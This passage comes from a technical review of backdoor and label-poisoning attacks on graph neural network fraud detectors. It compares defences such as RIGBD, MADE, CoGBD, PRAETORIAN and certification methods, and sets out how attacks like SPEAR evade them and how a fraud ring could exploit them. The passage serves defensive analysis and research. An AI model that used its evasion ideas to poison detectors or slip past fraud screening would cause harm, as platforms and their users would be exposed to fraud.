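|---|---|---|
| Random links | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Random links, placed on unimportant nodes | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Changes calculated for each graph | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Small, naturally occurring patterns | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Random links, correct labels | 0.73 | 0.69 |
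| Links designed to evade GNNExplainer | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The last row shows an adaptive attack, in which the attacker trains a generator to add links that GNNExplainer will leave out of its explanation. The attack barely reduced detection, but the generator was optimised only against GNNExplainer's link weights, so an attacker who targeted all seven measurements might do better.

False alarms are a greater obstacle. If a clean graph has a 25% chance of crossing each of the seven thresholds, it crosses 1.75 on average. At least one clean graph in eight must then cross two or more, however much the measurements overlap. If 1% of a platform's graphs were poisoned, fewer than one in ten flagged graphs would be poisoned. The published scores probably come from a more even mix of clean and poisoned graphs than the poisoning rates suggest. For triggers with correct labels, Downer and colleagues report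 an average F1 of 0.83 and an accuracy of 76% when crossing one threshold is enough to flag a graph. Those two scores cannot occur together if only 20% of the graphs are poisoned.

The method classifies whole graphs, so it would suit a detector that examines each user's network separately, like the one Zhang, Jia and colleagues attacked using Twitter data, but not one that classifies millions of accounts within a single graph.

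### Unlearning suspicious labels

*MADE* (Lin, Li and Wang, 2024) deals with poisoning during training. For detectors that classify accounts, it first compares the label the model predicts for each account with those it predicts for accounts up to two links away. For example, a poisoned seller stands out if it is predicted to be normal but is surrounded by predicted fraudsters. *MADE* flags as suspect the accounts whose agreement with their neighbours is unusually low or high, along with some whose labels the model learned most easily.

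MADE then ignores every link that touches a suspect account. It also trains the model to avoid the labels given to suspect accounts, which is called unlearning, and trains it normally on accounts that seem clean. The table shows the results against UGBA, averaged over three types of graph neural network.

| Network | Attack success before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
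| Cora | 90.3%, 1.7% | 80.4%, 76.4% |
| PubMed | 82.6%, 3.3% | 81.7%, 79.5% |
| OGB-arxiv | 64.8%, 0.02% | 62.1%, 59.7% |
| Flickr | 85.3%, 0.3% | 44.0%, 41.0% |

Some models lost far more accuracy than these averages suggest. One fell from 79.3% to 64.9% on Cora, and another from 81.9% to 71.7% on PubMed.

Lin and colleagues tested MADE against UGBA for single nodes and GTA for whole graphs, both of which predate it. Making the trigger's features look ordinary, as DPGBA does, might not defeat MADE, because the version for single nodes compares predicted labels. A clean-label attack could be harder to catch, because if the ring attaches its clusters to honest shops in honest neighbourhoods, each shop's label agrees with those around it.

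### Dropping links at random

RIGBD, the defence that Zhang, Lin and colleagues propose, relies on the trigger's own strength. If a cluster of fake accounts is the only reason a detector calls a seller "normal", the prediction should change sharply when the cluster disappears. The method has five steps:

1. Train a detector on the graph as it is, including any trigger.
2. Delete each link with a probability of 50% and recalculate the predictions. Repeat this 20 times, starting from the full graph each time.
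3. For each account *i*, add up how far its prediction moved: *s*(*i*) = Σ KL(*pᵢ*, *pᵢᵏ*). Here *pᵢ* holds the predicted probabilities with all links in place, *pᵢᵏ* holds those from round *k*, and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.
4. Rank the accounts by *s*. Take the label of the top account as the attacker's target label *t*, and go down the list until two accounts in a row have other labels. Every account above that point is a suspect.
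5. Train a new detector to minimise Σ log *f*(*v*)*ₜ* over the suspects plus the ordinary error over all other labelled accounts. The first sum falls as the detector becomes less confident that a suspect belongs to class *t*.

In steps 2 and 3, the detector uses only the features of each account's neighbours, not the account's own. If it used both, an account's own features would count for more whenever it lost links, so predictions for clean accounts could also change a lot.

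Deleting links one at a time would miss a trigger attached by two links, since one would always remain. If each round instead deletes each link with a 50% chance, both disappear in a quarter of the rounds, and the chance that they never both disappear in the same round is 0.3% over 20 rounds. For a trigger attached by five links, the chance that all five never disappear in the same round rises to 53%, although losing four may weaken the trigger enough to shift the prediction.

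Across three attacks and six networks, the defence RIGBD reduced the attack success rate to at most 0.34% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. On OGB-arxiv, it detected 85% to 96% of the poisoned nodes, and at least 90% of the nodes it flagged were poisoned.

The retraining in step 5 can compensate for poor detection. With weaker detection settings that found only 17% of the poisoned nodes, the attack succeeded 1.9% of the time after this retraining. It succeeded about 80% of the time when the researchers instead deleted those nodes and trained normally. Even deleting every poisoned node may not stop an attack. A model trained on clean Cora data still gave DPGBA's triggered nodes the target label 35% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing, because the triggers imitate the neighbours of genuine members of that class.

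### Attacks and defences after RIGBD

The SPEAR attack beat RIGBD by changing only the features of existing nodes. It adds no trigger links, so deleting links doesn't change the prediction sharply. Pan and colleagues found that SPEAR succeeded against RIGBD more than 60% of the time on every dataset they tried, and more than 89% on most. A ring could attempt something similar by editing its sellers' profiles.

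CoGBD, a defence by Pan and colleagues, tries to rebuild each node's features from its neighbours' and treats large errors as suspicious. They report that it works against both added nodes and altered features. They also prove that any effective backdoor makes poisoned nodes less like their neighbours on average. However, the difference can be too small to help detection. On OGB-arxiv, the average similarity was 0.81 for clean nodes and 0.09 for SPEAR's targets, but on Flickr the corresponding values were 0.32 and 0.31.

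*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) objects that earlier defences often delete many clean nodes or leave some of the trigger's effect in place. PRAETORIAN, the defence in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, addresses both problems with two scores for each node:

- **External influence** is how much the neighbours' predictions change when the operator hides the node's features.
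- **Internal correlation** is how easily an autoencoder can rebuild the node's hidden features from its surroundings. Trigger nodes follow a pattern, so they should be easy to rebuild.

An attacker can concentrate the trigger's effect in a few powerful nodes, which raises their external influence, or spread it over many weak ones, which raises their internal correlation. PRAETORIAN removes suspicious nodes and trains the model to unlearn their labels. It reduced the average attack success rate to 0.55%, while clean accuracy fell by about 0.6 points. Under rival defences, the average success rate was more than 20% according to the paper's abstract and 35% or more according to its introduction. Both figures are much worse than RIGBD's original results, so performance depends heavily on the test conditions.

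The researchers also tested attackers who knew about PRAETORIAN. To succeed at least 80% of the time, these attackers had to add so many trigger nodes that clean accuracy fell by more than 10 points, which an operator would probably notice. Attackers who kept accuracy normal succeeded at most 18.1% of the time. This is the strongest adaptive-test evidence for any defence in this section, but the same researchers designed both the attacks and the defence.

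CoGBD and PRAETORIAN use similar measurements, but CoGBD treats nodes as suspicious when they are hard to reconstruct, and PRAETORIAN does so when they are easy to reconstruct. Both can be right, since a fake account may closely match the rest of its cluster and still differ from the seller it supports. But an operator who used both would have to investigate accounts at both extremes.

### What a certificate promises

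A new attack could defeat any of these defences. A robustness certificate is a proof that covers every attack of a certain kind and size, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

The 2025 conference paper *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* certifies predictions against false labels. Let *y* be the correct labels of *m* accounts, *ỹ* a version the attacker has altered, and *ε* the share of labels the attacker can change. For an account *v*, the certificate promises that

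*f*(*v*; *ỹ*) = *f*(*v*; *y*) for every *ỹ* that differs from *y* in at most *εm* labels

where *f*(*v*; *y*) is the prediction of a detector trained on the labels *y*. In words, no choice of that many false labels can change the decision on this account. The decision may still be wrong, since the detector could have misjudged the account without any attack.

The proof uses the fact that training an infinitely wide neural network gives the same result as training a simpler model, a support vector machine. The operator can write that model's solution as a set of equations and have an optimisation program search all possible label changes. For a real network, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if the network is wide enough.

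The search becomes much slower as the number of labels grows. The largest graphs were about the size of Cora-ML, which has fewer than 3,000 papers, with 10 or 20 labelled papers per class. The two-class version of Cora-ML had only 20 labels, so changing 5% of them meant changing one. The table shows the share of a standard graph network's predictions that stay the same under the most damaging set of false labels.

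| Labels changed | Cora-ML, two classes | Citeseer, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 66% |
| 10% | 56% | 50% |
| 15% | 47% | 42% |

These numbers apply to an attacker who must pick one set of false labels to damage as many predictions as possible. A ring that wants to protect one seller can choose the labels that matter most for that seller, so certificates for individual accounts are more relevant. They are also weaker. No individual prediction had a certificate once the attacker could change four labels (20%) on Cora-ML, or 15% of the labels on Citeseer.

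### Guarantees for larger graphs

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, reach larger graphs by dividing the labels. A fixed formula assigns each label to one of *k* groups, the operator trains a separate network on each group, and the networks vote. A false label can affect only one network, so it changes at most one vote. If the winning class has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the result is safe against

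*r* = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *b*) / 2⌋

false labels. The brackets mean rounding down, and *b* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. If 61 of 81 networks vote "fraud" and 20 vote "normal", the ring needs more than 20 false labels to change the decision, wherever in the graph it places them.

More groups allow a larger margin but leave each network with fewer labels. With 80 groups on Cora-ML, each had about ten labels, and accuracy fell to roughly 40%, compared with 79% for one network trained on all the labels. Gosch and colleagues brought accuracy back to between 70% and 80% by spreading each group's own labels along links and then training that group's network on the most confident predictions.

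With *k* groups, the method can tolerate at most about *k*/2 false labels. For Cora-ML with 80 groups, the limit is 40 of 843 labels, or 4.7%, and it applies only to accounts on which all the networks agree. The method also works on OGB-arxiv with 9,600 labels. On the two-class version of Cora-ML, its average results were close to those of the exact certificate. With 5% false labels, 66.5% of predictions were both correct and certified, compared with 68.7% for the exact method. With 10% false labels, the figures were 36.2% and 32.6%.

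A platform has more labels to divide. If Facebook split the 240,000 human labels for its abusive-account detector into 1,000 groups, each group would still have 240. The two false labels that protected a seller in the score-propagation example could then change at most two of the 1,000 votes.

The method from Gosch and colleagues can also divide the links, which gives a guarantee against added and deleted links. They compare it with a model that ignores links, since fake links can't affect such a model and any useful certificate has to do better. Their method did better on small networks, but predicting the extra links it needs was too slow for OGB-arxiv.

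Neither certificate covers the backdoor made of linked fake accounts, because both apply only when the set of accounts is fixed and the accounts' features are correct. In this attack, the attackers open new accounts and write the profiles themselves.

### What the defences would do to fraud data

Most of these methods assume that linked accounts usually resemble one another, but fraudsters often link to accounts unlike their own because they need honest users as customers or cover. The three detectors that Choi and colleagues attacked were designed to handle such links.

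Pruning unusual links can therefore destroy evidence. In the score-propagation example, the detector flagged the ring's seller only because of its link to a known fraudster. If the seller has a polished profile and the fraudster has a poor one, pruning cuts that link. The seller's score falls from +0.05 to 0, and the detector no longer flags it. A ring that knew about the pruning could give its accounts different profiles so that pruning would cut the links between them. To preserve this evidence, an operator could leave out links between dissimilar accounts when it trains the detector but still send them to human reviewers.

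Removing outliers has a similar drawback because fraud is rare. If 1% of the accounts in the training data are fraudulent and the operator deletes the most unusual 3%, it could delete most of its examples of fraud.

RIGBD could misidentify real evidence as a trigger. When an account's only sign of fraud is a link to a known fraudster, deleting that link sharply changes the prediction, just as deleting a trigger would. If such an account ranks highest, RIGBD will treat "fraudulent" as the attacker's target label and train the detector to be less confident about real fraud.

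The stopping rule in step 4 also suits networks with many classes. OGB-arxiv has 40, so once the list reaches clean papers, two in a row will almost immediately have labels other than *t*. However, on a platform where 5% of labelled accounts are fraudulent and *t* is "normal", about 400 honest accounts would typically become suspects before two fraudulent ones appeared in a row, assuming the clean accounts are in random order. RIGBD would then train the detector to treat these honest accounts as less likely to be normal.

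Gosch and colleagues came closest to testing this problem in a simulation that varied the share of links that join nodes of the same class. Their certificates became useful when that share reached 60% and gave strong results above 70%. In Cora, 81% of links join papers on the same subject. An operator would have to measure the share in its own graph, and a ring could lower it by linking to honest users.

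The results in this section all come from citation networks, Flickr images, molecules, proteins, film casts and simulated graphs, not from accounts, reviews or transactions labelled as fraudulent. Tests against adaptive attackers are uneven. The UGBA and DPGBA attacks were built to defeat pruning and outlier detection, and did. The explanation-based method and PRAETORIAN withstood attacks designed by their own developers. The main experiments on MADE and RIGBD used only attacks that existed before those defences. Gosch and colleagues found that an attack designed for a single network was mostly ineffective against their voting networks, but they describe attacks tailored to the voting method as an open problem.

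An operator that tries one of these defences on its own data should count missed fraud separately, because clean accuracy can hide it. If 1% of accounts are fraudulent, PRAETORIAN's average loss of about 0.6 points of clean accuracy could mean that the detector misses 60% of them.
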